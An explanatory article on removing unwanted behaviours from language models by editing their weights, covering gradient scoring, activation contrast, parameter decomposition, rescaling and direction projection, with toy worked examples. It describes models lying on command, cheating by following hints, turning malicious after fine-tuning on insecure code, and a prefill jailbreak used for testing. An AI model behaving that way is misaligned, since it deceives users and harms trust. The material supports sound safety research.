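# Editing a model's weights to suppress misbehaviour, and what it costs in useful ability

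## What does it mean to suppress a behaviour in the weights?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Its weights, also called parameters, are billions of numbers that store what it learned in training and stay fixed while people use it. Trained models sometimes do things their developers don't want, such as lying when prompted to, writing malware, or copying a wrong answer because someone hinted it was right. Developers usually respond by adding an instruction to the prompt or by training the model further.

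Some researchers look for the particular weights behind the misbehaviour and delete, shrink or rewrite them. A weight edit is a lasting change of this kind, made to chosen weights without ordinary retraining. It requires full access to the weights, so most experiments use open models that anyone can download, generally with fewer than 35 billion weights. How well the findings carry over to the largest commercial systems is mostly a guess.

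### Weights, activations and directions

A model is a stack of layers, and most of the arithmetic inside a layer has the form y = Wx, where x is a list of numbers coming in, W is a grid of weights, and y is the list of numbers going out. Each entry of y is a weighted sum of the entries of x. The numbers in x and y are called activations, and the model computes them afresh for every input, using the same W each time.

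Consider a toy layer with three inputs and two outputs, whose weight matrix W has top row (2, 1, 0) and bottom row (1, 0, 3). In this example, the third input is high whenever a prompt calls for a falsehood. Changing the 3 to zero stops that input from affecting either output, since its weight in the top row is already zero.

| Prompt | x | y before the edit | y after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
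| A plain question | (1, 2, 0) | (4, 1) | (4, 1) |
| An order to lie | (1, 2, 4) | (4, 13) | (4, 1) |
| A novelist's request for a character who lies | (1, 2, 3) | (4, 10) | (4, 1) |

The edit doesn't affect the plain question, because a weight contributes nothing when its input is zero. It removes what the order to lie was adding to the output, as intended. But the novelist's request, in the last row, relied on the same weight, so its signal is gone too. Much of the trouble with weight editing arises this way, when useful and unwanted behaviours share weights.

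Real layers work the same way, but with thousands of inputs and millions of weights per grid. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the information at each token. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the feed-forward block as W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. Here h is the incoming list of activations, W₁ and W₂ are grids of weights, b₁ and b₂ are learned constants, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Each number between the two grids belongs to a neuron, which reads its input through one row of W₁ and writes its output through one column of W₂.

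Each layer's attention module and feed-forward block add their outputs to a running total, the residual stream, which passes from layer to layer. Because the stream is a sum, dozens of modules can add to it in the same direction, and deleting one contribution leaves the others in place.

A single neuron may respond strongly to several things that look unrelated to a person, so it often doesn't stand for one concept. Researchers therefore also work with directions. A direction is a vector in activation space, usually a mixture of many neurons, along which some property varies. The projection φᵀh, calculated by multiplying the direction φ and the activations h entry by entry and adding up the results, roughly measures how strongly the property is present. In the toy layer, the output direction (0, 1) tracks the call for a falsehood. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts correspond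 to directions as a useful approximation with substantial counterexamples. They also caution that even if a direction steers a model towards or away from refusing, the model may also represent refusal elsewhere.

### Prompts, steering, training and edits

A weight edit competes with better-known ways of changing what a model does.

| Method | What it changes | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | The input text | Anyone who controls the prompt |
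| Activation steering | Activations, while the model runs | Whoever runs the model, by switching it off |
| Further training | Many weights, often all of them | Whoever holds the weights, by training again or going back to an older copy |
| Weight edit | Chosen weights | Whoever holds the weights, by restoring the old values or by training |

An instruction in the prompt takes almost no effort to add and works at once, provided the defender controls the prompt. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where the defender does not. Whoever orders the model to lie may also write the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), and can delete the line about honesty. Deleting that line does not undo an edit to the weights.

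A prompt cannot restore the edited weights, but a differently worded prompt may still elicit the behaviour through weights that the edit missed. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot modify or replace the weights. This assumption is reasonable for a model that a company runs on its own servers, but it mostly fails for a model that anyone can download, because a person with the file can restore the old values or retrain the behaviour.

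Activation steering adds a vector to the activations, or removes one, while the model runs. The operator can turn it up, down or off for each request. The simplest version adds the same vector whatever the input. In the toy layer, subtracting (0, 12) brings the output for the order to lie back to (4, 1), but it also changes the output for the plain question to (4, −11). A weight edit changes the output by an amount that depends on the input, here −3 times the last entry of x, so the output for the plain question stays the same.

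Steering and editing overlap, however. Removing a direction φ of length one from a layer's output Wx gives (I − φφᵀ)Wx, where I is the identity matrix. Permanently replacing W with (I − φφᵀ)W gives exactly the same output. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) describes a shift in activations as a very restricted weight update, confined to a single direction. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) places prompts, steering vectors and weights on a continuum from volatile to rigid. The choice between steering and editing therefore depends largely on how permanent the change should be and who should be able to reverse it.

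Fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples, also changes weights, but an optimisation procedure adjusts them to make the example answers more likely, and nobody decides in advance which weights will change most. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of ways to adapt a model, rates full fine-tuning as hard to reverse and prone to affect unrelated behaviour. (Some lighter methods freeze the original weights and train a small add-on, which can be removed.) A weight edit comes with a list of exactly what changed. If the editor halved some weights, doubling them restores the model, but restoring deleted weights requires a copy of the originals.

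### The hope and the worry

The case for editing rests on the empirical assumption that a fault depends on a small number of weights and that one can identify them. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, compare the approach to lesion studies in neuroscience, where damage to one area of the brain can take away one ability and leave others intact. To weaken a model's ability to produce harmful answers, they set roughly 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of its weights to zero, which is 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion. What counts as a small number varies, however. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues rescale 4 per cent of the weights in every grid they edit, a share thousands of times larger.

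If the edit works, it suppresses the misbehaviour without requiring an extra prompt or extra components when the model runs, and it leaves nearly everything else about the model unchanged.

The weights behind the fault may also do useful work, like the 3 in the toy layer. The superposition hypothesis gives a general reason to expect some overlap. It holds that models represent many more concepts than their activations have dimensions, so concepts have to share dimensions. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis, but researchers keep finding neurons that respond to several concepts, whatever the cause. Orgad and colleagues guard against the overlap by scoring how much weights matter for harmful answers and for ordinary ones, then sparing those that matter most for the ordinary ones. This protects useful abilities only as far as the ordinary examples cover them, so a novelist's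 requests are unprotected if the set includes none like them.

A researcher can identify a mechanism, confirm by experiment that it contributes to a behaviour, and still fail to control that behaviour reliably. Barez and colleagues list several reasons for this. For example, other parts of a model can compensate for the damage, and an intervention that works on one model may not transfer to another.

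### Faults to practise on

Researchers need models with known faults to test their edits on, so they often use model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a particular fault. The name comes from biology, where flies and mice stand in for animals that are harder to study. Hubinger, Schiefer and colleagues (2023), in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, proposed a scale of realism for them. At the bottom, researchers train or prompt the fault in directly, which shows only that a model can have it. At the top, the fault appears even though the developers designed the training to prevent it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, argue that the organism should also keep its general ability and produce natural-looking output, because conclusions from a damaged model may not carry over to a healthy one. A fault recently installed with a narrow dataset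 may also be easier to remove by editing than one that developed alongside everything else the model learned.

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the original case, a model fine-tuned on code with security holes, with no comment or explanation attached. Afterwards it gave malicious or violent answers to harmless questions unrelated to code. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Both the prompt and the content of the bad answer must lie outside the subject of the fine-tuning, and the model must show a real change in behaviour rather than a drop in competence. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice that goes on to give bad medical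 advice doesn't qualify. Emergent misalignment is relevant to weight editing because one narrow cause produces many kinds of misbehaviour, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that they depend on some of the same weights.

### How to tell whether an edit worked

An edit can fail in several ways, and no single number measures them all. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, judge a method by whether the behaviour goes away (immediate suppression), whether it stays away after more training (durability), and whether general ability survives (retained capability). Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also check how the model responds to legitimate requests that resemble the bad ones (selectivity).

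Immediate suppression is the drop in the rate of a behaviour right after the edit. The rate is the share of test prompts that produce the behaviour, using prompts chosen to bring it out. Measuring it is mostly a matter of deciding what counts as the behaviour. To measure lying, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues put each question to the unedited model plainly and record the answer as its belief. Then they tell the model to lie, and count a reply as a lie only if it contradicts that belief. They drop the factual questions that the model gets wrong when asked plainly, so that ignorance doesn't count as dishonesty. The model organism built by He and colleagues cheats by following hints. They take the questions it answers correctly without a hint and count how many answers flip to the wrong option when the hint is added. A model that normally refuses harmful requests has a low rate before any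 edit, so Orgad and colleagues test under jailbreaks, which are tricks that get around refusal, such as writing the opening of a compliant answer and letting the model continue.

A second model usually judges open-ended answers, and the measured rate of misbehaviour can change with the choice of judge and the score at which an answer counts as misbehaviour. A model that produces only gibberish would also pass, because it never lies or explains how to make a weapon. Domingues and colleagues score coherence separately and leave incoherent answers out of the rate.

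Retained capability is how well the edited model still does the useful things it could do before. Researchers compare scores before and after the edit on standard benchmarks such as MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions across many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and IFEval (following instructions exactly). They also measure perplexity on a sample of ordinary text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A perplexity of 10 is roughly equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens. When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues choose among versions of an edit, they reject any that raises perplexity to at least 1.15 times the original. Perplexity is quick to measure and needs no judge to grade the model's answers, but it averages over the whole sample,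 so it may barely change when one skill is damaged.

Any comparison of edits has to measure both suppression and capability. A stronger edit tends to remove more of the behaviour but also do more harm elsewhere, so testing only one strength is not very informative. Researchers vary the strength and plot suppression against capability. Separability is how far an edit can reduce the behaviour before it also reduces useful ability.

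Selectivity is the degree to which an edit changes the target behaviour without changing closely related legitimate behaviour. Ostermann and colleagues include this in what they call specificity, which also covers general ability, but it deserves its own test because the usual benchmarks contain few legitimate requests that resemble requests for the target behaviour. An edited model could keep its full MMLU score but refuse to write a villain. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tested selectivity with 150 legitimate requests for a false statement: 50 for a story in which a character asserts it, 50 for a role-play persona who believes it, and 50 for a counterfactual that assumes it. They recorded whether the model complied, corrected the claim or refused. They could therefore detect when an edited model spoiled a story by having the character tell the truth, which a count of refusals would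 miss.

Durability is how far the suppression survives later training. People often fine-tune models after release, especially open ones, and most of them aren't trying to revive an old fault. He et al. retrain each suppressed model in two ways and measure the behaviour again. One way uses the kind of data that caused the fault, which is roughly what an attacker with the weights would do. The other uses unrelated reasoning problems, which is closer to what an ordinary customer would do. If the fault returns after the reasoning problems, the suppression was clearly shallow. If it returns after the bad examples, the result is harder to interpret, because enough bad examples can teach the fault to a model that never had it. A fair test therefore compares the number of examples needed to bring the behaviour back with the number needed to teach it from scratch.

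## How are the weights behind a behaviour found?

Researchers use shortcuts to find the weights behind a behaviour. Nobody deletes the weights one at a time to see what changes, because a model with 8 billion weights would need 8 billion tests, each over many examples. Some researchers estimate what each deletion would do, and others compare the model's activity on inputs that do and don't give it a reason to misbehave. A more ambitious approach is to split the weight matrices into simpler parts and look for the one that produces the behaviour.

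### Scoring weights by gradient

Orgad and colleagues estimate the effect of every deletion at once. They start from examples of the bad behaviour, each a harmful request with a harmful answer, and compute the loss

L = −log p(answer | request),

which is low when the model gives that answer a high probability. The gradient g of the loss with respect to a weight w is a slope. It measures how fast L would change if w rose slightly and every other weight stayed put. One forward and one backward pass through the model produce this slope for all the weights together.

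To get from a slope to a deletion, they use a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the loss as a straight line near the weight's current value. Moving the weight by a small amount δ changes the loss by about δ × g. Deleting the weight moves it from w to zero, so δ = −w, and

change in L ≈ −w × g.

The score is s = w × g, so a deletion changes the loss by about −s. If s is negative, deleting the weight raises the loss on the harmful answer, which means that the weight was helping to produce it. Take a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.4. Its score is −0.2, and setting it to zero raises the loss by about 0.2. Because the loss is a negative logarithm, the probability of the harmful answer falls to e^(−0.2), or about 82 per cent of what it was. (In a real model one weight rarely matters this much.)

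Orgad and colleagues average the scores over 412 harmful requests, with answers written by a jailbroken copy of the same model. They adapted the score from SNIP, a method for making networks smaller, where the sign doesn't matter because any influential weight is worth keeping. The sign matters here because a weight with a large positive score makes the harmful answer less likely, so deleting it would make that answer more likely.

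To find the weights that ordinary answers also need, they score all the weights again on 412 ordinary instructions and answers from Alpaca, a public training set, after filtering out anything related to safety. This time they drop the sign, because they want to protect any weight with a large influence on ordinary answers and they consider the direction of that influence noisy and hard to interpret. They then delete the weights that are in the top fraction q of the harmful list but not in the top fraction p of the ordinary list.

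Three invented weights show how the rule works:

| Weight | Gradient on harmful answers | Score on harmful answers | Size of score on ordinary answers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.20 | 0.01 | Delete |
| −0.8 | 0.3 | −0.24 | 0.15 | Keep, because ordinary answers need it |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.30 | 0.02 | Keep, because it works against harmful answers |

The weight of −0.8 supports harmful answers slightly more than the weight of 0.5 does, but it is kept. The preservation set therefore weakens suppression while helping to retain capability, and the choice of p and q sets the balance. Orgad and colleagues choose these values by testing different settings on 100 further harmful requests. Among the settings that bring harmfulness below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, they take the one with the best accuracy on trivia questions. If no setting gets that low, they take the least harmful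 one that loses at most a tenth of the trivia accuracy. Trivia accuracy is the only measure of useful ability at this stage, which is convenient but narrow.

Small choices in the set-up also affect how useful the scores are. Chat models normally receive text wrapped in markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Orgad and colleagues found the scores much more useful without these markers. They guess that the markers shift the scores towards weights that handle the layout of a conversation. They also found that 412 ordinary examples worked better than 128, with no meaningful gain from adding more.

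The straight-line estimate is reliable only for small changes, and deleting a weight may not be a small change. It also scores each weight as if it were the only one deleted. If either of two weights is enough to produce an answer, each can score close to zero, even though deleting both would stop the answer. The scores are therefore best used to find candidate weights with little compute, which the researchers then delete together and test.

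A list of weights that passes the test still covers only part of the mechanism. Orgad and colleagues describe the weights they found as necessary for the behaviour but not sufficient. When they keep only those weights and set the rest to zero, the model collapses, because writing a harmful answer also takes grammar, vocabulary and everything else any answer requires.

### Comparing activity under paired prompts

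Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues run the model on pairs of prompts that contain the same question but opposite instructions, and look for inputs that are much more active under one instruction than the other. They use neither gradients nor example answers.

For lying, the researchers use 25 general-knowledge questions, such as the capital of France, and write one version that asks for a false answer and another that asks for a true one. To get a false answer, they tell the model to lie, to answer wrongly for a made-up story, or to answer wrongly as an honest mistake. Because some models tend to reply "true" when told to lie, the researchers also build sets from 24 statements, half true and half false, so that a bias towards one word isn't mistaken for dishonesty. Combining these questions, statements and instructions gives five families of prompts, and the researchers use validation data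 to pick the best family for each model.

In a layer y = Wx, each entry of x is an input channel, and the weights in column j of W all multiply channel j. For a given prompt, the researchers take the channel's value at every token, square the values, add them up and take the square root. This is the channel norm, a measure of how active the channel was while the model read the prompt. They average it over the false-answer prompts to get n_F and over the truthful prompts to get n_T. The contrast is

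c = v × n_F − (1 − v) × n_T, where v = r / (1 + r).

The contrast is positive only if the false-answer activity, n_F, is more than 1/r times the truthful activity, n_T. For lying, r is set to 0.37, so v is about 0.27 and n_F has to be more than 2.7 times n_T.

Suppose a channel has an average norm of 6 when the model is ordered to answer falsely and 1.5 when it is ordered to answer truthfully. Its contrast is 0.27 × 6 − 0.73 × 1.5, or about +0.53. A channel with norms of 3 and 1.5 is twice as active under orders to lie, but its contrast is 0.27 × 3 − 0.73 × 1.5, or about −0.28. The contrast is positive only when the ratio of the two norms exceeds about 2.7. This threshold also keeps prompt length alone from making the contrast positive. Questions with a false-answer order are longer, at 14 to 19 tokens against 12, and a longer prompt has a larger norm because there are more terms to add,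 but this can raise the ratio to about 1.26 at most.

Each weight's score is its size multiplied by its channel's contrast, |w| × c. A weight of 0.5 scores about +0.26 in the first channel and −0.14 in the second. The researchers select the 4 per cent of weights with the highest scores in each matrix.

That 4 per cent overstates how many weights matter. Only 0.1 to 0.8 per cent of the weights sit in channels with a positive contrast and so have positive scores. The rest of the 4 per cent score just below zero and are mostly tiny, with a median size about a twenty-fifth of the median for all weights. On the main lying benchmark, editing only the weights with positive scores works as well as editing the full 4 per cent, and editing only the rest has almost no effect.

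Both factors in the score are necessary. Ranking weights by size times activity under a single order, with no contrast, selects large, highly active weights that the model uses for everything, and editing those multiplies perplexity by a factor of 2 to 600,000.

An older way of contrasting two conditions ranks the weights by |w| × n_F and again by |w| × n_T, then keeps those at the top of the first list but not the second. Of all the weights that either this rule or the newer one picks, at most 4 per cent are picked by both, even though the two rules seem similar.

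An example with invented numbers and a cutoff of 1.0 on both lists shows why. A weight of 0.5 in a channel with norms of 2.1 and 1.9 scores 1.05 on the false-answer list and 0.95 on the truthful list. The set difference includes it, although the channel hardly distinguishes the two orders. A weight of 0.8 in the channel with norms of 6 and 1.5 scores 4.8 and 1.2, which puts it on both lists. The set difference excludes it, although its channel is four times as active when the model is ordered to lie. The contrast score excludes the first weight and includes the second. In a matched comparison, it also produced more honest answers than the set difference, by 13.6 percentage points on average.

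Orgad and colleagues also use a set difference to select which weights to prune. Their rule shares the second of these properties, since it spares any weight that ranks high on the ordinary list, however much that weight contributes to harm. In their case this is deliberate, because they would rather leave some of the harmful behaviour in place than delete a weight that ordinary answers depend on.

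The contrast method is sensitive to the value of r and to the choice of prompts. The researchers took r from an earlier search rather than tuning it for this experiment, but across the values they tried on Llama-3.1-8B, the share of honest answers ranged from 65 to 94 per cent. The selection of weights is also noisy with only 25 prompts, since masks built from two separate sets of 25 share only about half of their informative weights (49 to 58 per cent). Several different selections can evidently reduce lying, which is a reason to be cautious about calling any one of them "the lying weights".

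The timing of the measurement also matters. The researchers record activity while the model reads the prompt. When they recorded it on the answer's tokens instead, the resulting edit achieved at most a fifth of the gain. They take this as a sign that the relevant weights act on the instruction itself, before the model starts answering.

The contrast score doesn't measure whether a channel affects the answer. A channel could be highly active when the model is told to lie because it responds to the word "incorrectly", without affecting anything important. Sparse probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train to pick out the few neurons whose activity predicts, for example, a hallucinated answer, have the same limitation. The gradient score at least estimates an effect on the output.

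### Splitting the matrices into parts

Both scores rate weights one at a time, but there is little reason to think that a model's computation divides up that way. A behaviour might depend on a pattern of small contributions from thousands of weights, each of which also belongs to other patterns. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to recover these patterns.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts:

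W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each part has a read direction v and a write direction u. Given an input x, it computes the number vᵀx, which measures how far x points along v, and adds that much of u to the output. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for the superposition hypothesis's prediction that a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

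The toy layer's matrix, with rows (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 3), splits into three parts, each of which reads one input. The part for the third input, the falsehood signal, reads (0, 0, 1) and writes (0, 3), so removing it removes only that signal. The matrix also splits into two parts, one for each row. The part for the bottom row reads (1, 0, 3) and writes (0, 1), so it combines the falsehood signal with the first input. Both splits add up exactly to the matrix, so arithmetic alone can't show which one describes how the layer works. The researchers therefore add conditions based on how the model behaves when parts are missing.

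They train the parts to satisfy four:

- The parts add up to the original weights. A leftover term covers whatever they miss, and training keeps it small.
- As few parts as possible matter on any given input.
- The parts that matter on an input are enough to produce the model's output, whichever of the other parts one leaves in or takes out.
- Each part is simple. Having rank one goes most of the way, and a penalty on parts that matter too often discourages training from merging two unrelated jobs into one part.

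A second neural network is trained to estimate how much each part matters, giving it a causal importance g between 0 and 1 at every token. A value of 1 means the part has to stay, and a value of 0 means it should be possible to remove the part, wholly or partly, without changing the output. Training tests these estimates by multiplying each part by a number between g and 1, running the altered model, and penalising any change in its output.

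The third condition is the hardest to meet, and it is the reason for choosing the removals adversarially. Suppose one part adds 5 to a word's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all the supposedly unimportant parts together would wrongly class both as unimportant. The model uses both, and removing just one would change the prediction. Anyone who relied on the weaker test and edited one of them would therefore change the model's predictions unexpectedly.

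Decompositions that explain nothing about the model can also pass a weak test. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a lookup table with one made-up part for every text in the training data. Each part gives the right output on its own text and is marked unimportant on all the others. The table reproduces the model perfectly when only the part for the current text is on, but fails if some of the other parts stay on, because they interfere.

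With thousands of parts, checking every combination is impossible, and random combinations can easily miss the damaging ones. So, besides random removals, the researchers use gradient ascent to search for the combination that disturbs the output most, and train the parts to withstand it. For example, when they trace how the model closes the bracket in "< u , v", a set of only 14 parts correctly predicts ">" under random removals but fails completely when this search sets how much of the remaining parts to leave in.

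The test model has four layers and 67 million weights, less than a hundredth of the size of Llama-3.1-8B. Its 24 weight matrices were split into 38,912 parts, about 10,000 of which were still in use after training. On average, 205 of those 10,000, or about 2 per cent, matter at any one token.

The decomposition is still only an approximation. The original model's loss on ordinary text is 2.71. With only the important parts switched on, the loss is between 2.94 and 3.02, which the original reached after roughly a tenth of its training. The decomposition also isn't fully robust. The researchers measure disturbance by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. It is 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 25 after 160 steps, so removing some combinations of "unimportant" parts ruins the output. Bushnaq and colleagues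 argue that perfect robustness may be the wrong goal, since an adversary can also exploit stray noise that no realistic edit would touch, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

### An edit by hand

To show that the parts are useful for editing, Bushnaq and colleagues changed how the model completes emoticons. After a colon, a semicolon or an X, the model sometimes has to predict the rest of a face such as ":)" or "XD". They wanted it to complete every face as the surprised ":o" and to treat other colons as before. Making "o" more likely after every colon wouldn't work, because most colons aren't part of emoticons.

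In a feed-forward matrix in the third of the four layers, they found six parts that respond to the opening character of an emoticon and hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They took one of the six, left its read direction alone, and replaced its write direction with one that raises the probability of "o". The new matrix is

W′ = W − (u + αô)vᵀ,

where ô is a vector of length one pointing in the direction for "o", and α sets the strength. Subtracting uvᵀ removes the old part. The new part has a minus sign because this particular part's reading, vᵀx, happens to be negative on emoticons, and the two negatives cancel.

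As intended, the edit made the model predict "o" where the part was active, but it also shifted some predictions elsewhere. The researchers measured these side effects as KL divergence, both within 20 tokens of an emoticon and across the rest of the dataset. For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters, small add-ons to the same matrix, to make the same change while disturbing the surrounding text as little as possible. An adapter trained on 10 examples had smaller side effects than the hand edit near the emoticons but larger ones in the rest of the text. With 947 examples, the adapter had smaller side effects in both.

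Ordinary training did better when it had plenty of examples. But the comparison favours training slightly more than it appears to, because the researchers used the emoticon part to find the adapters' training examples, so training also relied on the decomposition. They also measured success only at tokens where that part is active, so an emoticon that activated only the other five parts would not have counted as a miss.

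Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked. They chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few parts devoted only to them. Lying or helping with malware may have no such parts, and a four-layer model is too weak to show either in a form worth studying. A more careful choice of write direction might do less damage, because they used the first editing technique they tried and one layer still processes the edited signal before the output.

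### Tying the parts to activations

In a May 2026 post, narrated on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), the researchers who made the emoticon edit called their approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". A test four months later suggests that this was optimistic. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied the method to one matrix in each of three larger models. They then showed a language model four passages on which a part was active and one on which a different part was active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. For the Bushnaq method on Qwen-3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, it scored 22 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

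Cao and colleagues think the problem is the training signal. The Bushnaq method scores a part by its effect on the model's final output, which in a deep model is many layers away. In their own method, each part has to help reproduce the output of its own matrix. They also pair each part with one feature of the activations, a pattern that is usually absent and that an encoder learns to detect. A part counts as on only when its feature is present, and about 32 parts are on at a typical token. The judge scored 57 per cent on these parts in Qwen-3-8B.

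They then measured how localised an edit is. Using a separately trained set of features, so as not to mark their own work, they pick a target feature, find the parts that seem to affect it most, subtract those parts from the weight matrix and run the model on a million tokens of text. The measure is

localisation = change in the target ÷ (change in the target + change in all other features).

If the target changes by 2 and all the other features together by 38, localisation is 0.05. Because some methods produce stronger parts than others, they also divide by the localisation that comes from deleting the same number of randomly chosen parts. A ratio of 1 means that choosing the parts was no better than chance. The results for one target feature at a time were:

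| Model | Cao and colleagues: localisation | Ratio to random | Bushnaq method: localisation | Ratio to random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.040 | 3.1 | 0.017 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.013 | 2.7 | 0.004 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.053 | 6.7 | 0.020 | 0.9 |

When they averaged over target sets of 1 to 50 features in Qwen-3-8B, the ratios were 11.1 and 0.8.

These ratios make the edits look more precise than they are. A localisation of 0.053 means that about 95 per cent of the measured change fell on untargeted features, although it was spread over thousands of them. On Qwen-3-8B, the new method's localisation is less than three times the old one's, a much smaller gap than the ratios of 6.7 and 0.9 suggest. A simpler variant, which Cao and colleagues adapted from an existing tool called a transcoder, had almost as high a localisation on Qwen-3-8B (0.050) and a better ratio on Gemma-2-2B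 (4.3), so exactly how parts are tied to activations may not matter much.

An edit would also use these parts differently from how they are trained. During training, a part contributes only when its feature is present, but subtracting uvᵀ from the matrix changes the output for every input with some component along v, including inputs on which the part was supposed to be off. The adversarial removals in the older method are meant to guard against this interference. Cao and colleagues left these removals out after finding that they gave mixed results or made things worse, but concede that they might make the parts easier to edit if someone could get them to work.

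The experiment on Qwen-3-8B covers one matrix out of more than two hundred. The only model decomposed in full is GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 72 such matrices, which were split into a total of 442,368 parts. The targets were sampled features, not misbehaviours, so it is an open question how well the method would find the weights behind a misbehaviour such as lying.

### What the methods need and assume

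| Method | Gradients | Examples | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient scoring (Orgad and colleagues) | Yes | 412 harmful answers and 412 ordinary ones | Producing the harmful answers and testing cutoffs |
| Activation contrast (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues) | No | About 25 pairs of prompts, no answers | About 22,000 trial answers per model to choose the settings |
| Parameter decomposition (Bushnaq and colleagues) | Yes | Ordinary text, no labels | Training the parts and the importance network, with an adversarial search at each step |
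| Parts tied to activations (Cao and colleagues) | Yes | Ordinary text, no labels | Training on 2 billion tokens |

Scoring the weights by activation contrast takes little compute, since all five prompt families together need forward passes on just 196 prompts. This step needs no labelled answers, but choosing among the 30 combinations of prompt family and strength means generating and grading thousands of them. Decomposition also postpones the labelling, because it produces its parts without examples of misbehaviour and someone then has to work out which of the ten thousand parts relate to lying.

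Gradient scoring assumes that gradients at the current weights predict the effect of deleting weights, and that a few hundred ordinary instructions represent everything worth protecting. Activation contrast requires the two prompts in a pair to differ only in the behaviour being studied, which is hard to arrange. Prompts that asked for a wrong answer as part of a story were better than direct orders to lie for locating the weights to edit to stop lying. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues conclude that the contrast tracks orders to state a falsehood rather than an intention to deceive.

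Parameter decomposition assumes that a model's computation breaks up into simple parts, most of them inactive at any moment. It probably also requires the behaviour to be reasonably common in the text used to train the parts. Emoticons are common in web text, but system prompts that order a model to lie are rare there, so a decomposition trained on such text might not give the resulting lying a part of its own.

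## How is the finding turned into an edit?

The edit depends on what was found, and different edits remove different things from the model. If the finding is a set of suspect weights, an editor can shrink them, delete them or flip their signs. If it is a direction in the model's activations, the editor can change the weights so that the model no longer writes along it. An editor who has found neither can train a copy of the model to misbehave, then subtract the resulting weight change from the original.

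### Rescaling chosen weights

The simplest edit multiplies the chosen weights by a constant:

W′ = W ⊙ (1 + αM).

M is a mask of the same shape as W, with a 1 at each chosen weight and a 0 everywhere else, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The edit multiplies each chosen weight by 1 + α and leaves the rest unchanged. An α of −0.5 halves the chosen weights, −1 sets them to zero and −2 reverses their signs.

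In the toy layer, the chosen weight is the one with value 3, which carries the falsehood signal to the second output. The table shows the second output for each value of α.

| α | The weight becomes | Plain question | Order to lie | Novelist's request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 13 | 10 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 7 | 5.5 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −2 | −3 | 1 | −11 | −8 |

Reversing the sign of this weight can cancel contributions from other modules as well as removing its own, which is all that deletion does. If another module adds a further 12 to the same output when someone orders the model to lie, deleting the weight leaves a total of 13, while reversing it brings the total down to 1. Reversal can overshoot on inputs where nothing else needs cancelling, as in the last row of the table.

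Orgad and colleagues delete the weights they select, and Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues rescale theirs. A mask can also cover whole units, such as neurons or attention heads. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) includes two such edits to a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, both aimed at benchmark scores, not misbehaviour. One doubles 21 columns of feed-forward weights (α = 1), which doubles the contribution of 21 neurons to the layer's output. The other sets all 262,144 output weights of a single attention head to zero.

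### Projecting out a direction

When the finding is a direction, the editor can remove it from everything a matrix writes. Let r be a misbehaviour direction of length one, for instance the average activation while the model lies minus the average while it answers truthfully, rescaled. The edit is

W′ = (I − r rᵀ)W.

The edit changes an output y to y − (rᵀy)r. If r = (0.6, 0.8) and y = (2, 1), the projection rᵀy is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the edit subtracts 2r = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The result has no component along r, because 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. The part of the output at right angles to r is unchanged. A gentler version subtracts only a fraction of the component along r. In this example, subtracting half would leave (1.4, 0.2).

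Projection removes the whole component along r, whatever produced it. In the toy layer, the direction (0, 1) tracks the call for a falsehood, and projecting it out sets the bottom row of W to zero. That removes the unwanted 3 but also the 1 beside it, so the output for the plain question changes from (4, 1) to (4, 0). Projection also removes negative components, so if a strongly negative value along r represented that an answer should be honest, that signal is lost along with the signal for lying. Any useful direction that isn't at right angles to r also loses its component along r.

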